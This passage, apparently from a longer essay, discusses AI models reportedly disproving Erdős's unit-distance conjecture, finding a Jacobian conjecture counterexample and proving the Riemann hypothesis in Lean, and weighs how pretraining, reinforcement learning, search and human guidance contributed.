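Microsoft's base model MAI-2 makes a better test possible. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft measured the model's loss on OpenAI's code at 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because the two models split text into tokens in the same way. If both received the same later training and then solved roughly the same problems, loss would look like a good measure of what pretraining provides. A large difference would mean that loss leaves out something important.

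### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which has three such pairs. Four points can form two equilateral triangles that share a side, which gives five.

For large numbers of points, a square grid gives many pairs one unit apart if we choose the right unit. In a 100 × 100 grid, 19,800 pairs of points are directly next to each other. But 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so by Pythagoras's theorem a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps. If we shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, 72,144 pairs are one unit apart. Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more ways, so the number of pairs one unit apart grows slightly faster than the number of points.

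Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. Specifically, for any fixed ε above zero, every large enough set of n points should have fewer than n^(1 + ε) pairs at a distance of one unit. In May 2026 an AI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least that many pairs. The Decoder reported that the model was an internal one at OpenAI and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

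Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, regards the result as a real conceptual advance. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports his reasons. The model did not find its answer by simple brute-force search, and it introduced some small new abstractions. But it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan does not think it made the kind of sudden leap between seemingly unrelated things that Einstein made.

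By this description, the model did more than the person who found a new route by combining two timetables, since it needed concepts that were not in its sources. It is hard to say how much more, because most human mathematics also combines existing ideas with a few new ones. Mullainathan is only one commentator, and specialists in geometry might judge the abstractions differently.

### A map that cannot be reversed

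The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). We can always reverse it, because an output of (u, v) must have come from (u − v², v).

A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. In the example, it is 1 everywhere. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so we can reverse it locally. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, we can reverse the whole map with a polynomial map.

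A spiral ramp shows why that might fail. Within any short stretch of the ramp, each point lies above a different point on the ground, but after one full turn a walker is back above the starting point. The walker's position over the ground is therefore not enough to tell which level they have reached. The conjecture implied that polynomial maps with a constant determinant never behave like this.

They can, as it turned out. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. (Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his social media post.) The map turns three numbers into three others:

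F(x, y, z) = (A³z + y²AB, y + 3xA²z + 3xy²B, 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

where A = 1 + xy and B = 4 + 3xy

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

Anyone can check the table by hand. At the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map with proof software on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture is still open for maps with two variables.

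The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The map's polynomials have degrees as high as 7, so the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. That allows 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but the formula beside it comes to 1,329.) Three general polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each), so we would not expect so many cancellations without some underlying reason.

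Tao's post gives such a reason, which emerged after the discovery. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which of the roots 1, 2 and 3 goes in the linear factor. Multiplying the two factors gives the same cubic every time, so the map from pairs of factors to cubics sends three different inputs to one output.

Locally, however, we can still reverse this map. Suppose that the linear factor has the root 1, and somebody changes both factors very slightly. The new cubic will have one root near 1 and the others near 2 and 3, so we can tell which root belongs to the linear factor. (The factors also need a fixed scale, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.)

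Pairs of factors have more than three coordinates, so Tao restricts the map to cubics that satisfy a certain condition. He shows that polynomial formulas can describe the remaining pairs with exactly three unrestricted numbers. He calls this a miracle and writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. With these three numbers as coordinates, the map is essentially the one that Alpöge and Fable found.

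Tao wrote his explanation after Fable found the map, and he does not discuss how Fable found it or whether its approach was new. The parts of his explanation are familiar algebra, which may make the counterexample seem like a recombination of known ideas, but Fable may have found it in a similar way or a completely different one.

It is clearer that the model did more than continue text as its writers would have. Before July 2026, no writer could have supplied the counterexample. An honest account of the conjecture would have called it unsolved, and so would a perfect imitator of such accounts.

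### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a limit on the error in the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x from 2,657 upwards is smaller than √x × ln x / (8π), which is about 550 when x is a million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose important zeros all lie in a strip one unit wide. He proposed that they all lie on the line down the centre of the strip.

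An OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026. This weaker statement only requires all the zeros to keep some fixed distance from the edges of the strip. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof used many things that people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

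On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions and is vastly more important in Keating's view. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, they compiled all 175,187 files and checked that the statement matched Riemann's and that the proof made no extra assumptions.

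How the proof works is much less clear. Claude also wrote an explanation in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to release it. At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work. Alpöge has said that he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. According to PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math’s Most Infamous Unsolved Problem*, he helped guide Claude towards combining two mathematical ideas.

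Keating's first impression was that this proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's. James Maynard, also at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was.

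Many mathematicians had expected a proof to require new theory, meaning concepts that explain why the hypothesis is true. The newspaper compares this to the invention of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. If Claude's proof contains such concepts, it is strong evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange what people have written, although it would not refute Zahavy's narrower claim about physics. If the proof uses only known techniques, then existing mathematics already contained enough to settle the question, and people had been unable to put it all together. The result would still be new, but it would resemble, on a vastly larger scale, the questions that Abreu and colleagues built from facts known to different experts.

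### Dividing the credit

All three discoveries meet the most demanding of the three standards, that of a new result, because nobody knew them before. The discoveries alone don't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning, search and human direction each contributed, because the work involved some mixture of them.

In his announcement, Alpöge credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample, and Fable with work that led to the map itself. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge steered the research towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A non-mathematician using the same model might not have chosen a promising direction, but we know of no human direction that had been enough without the model.

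Search and checking almost certainly mattered for the Riemann proof. If Claude had written all 17 million lines in one pass without correcting anything, it would have needed an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of making no mistakes. It is far more plausible that Claude made mistakes and fixed them, with Lean rejecting steps that did not follow. Correcting mistakes this way keeps them from compounding as they do in the theorem about imitation learning.

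A list of solved problems is weak evidence of how reliably a model can solve the next one, because it leaves out the failed attempts. A counterexample refutes a conjecture even if the model finds it only once in 10,000 attempts, just as a base model can solve a competition problem once in many tries. OpenAI had also posed open problems to earlier models without groundbreaking results, but the successes attract far more attention than the failures.

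Pretraining probably supplied most of the mathematical knowledge. Keating's remark about the quasi-Riemann proof suggests that the model had absorbed many partial ideas from the literature and could combine them, which few people have the time or memory to do. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to pursue such combinations through long arguments, or it may have made them do more often what they already could, and the finished proofs look the same in either case.

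AlphaGo's developers measured what each part contributed by running a tournament between versions with different parts removed. A similar test in mathematics would give the same open problems to the base model and to versions with more and less reinforcement learning, varying the time and human guidance each version received. Researchers would have to run every version before anyone published a solution, because a model trained after that might succeed only because it had read the answer.
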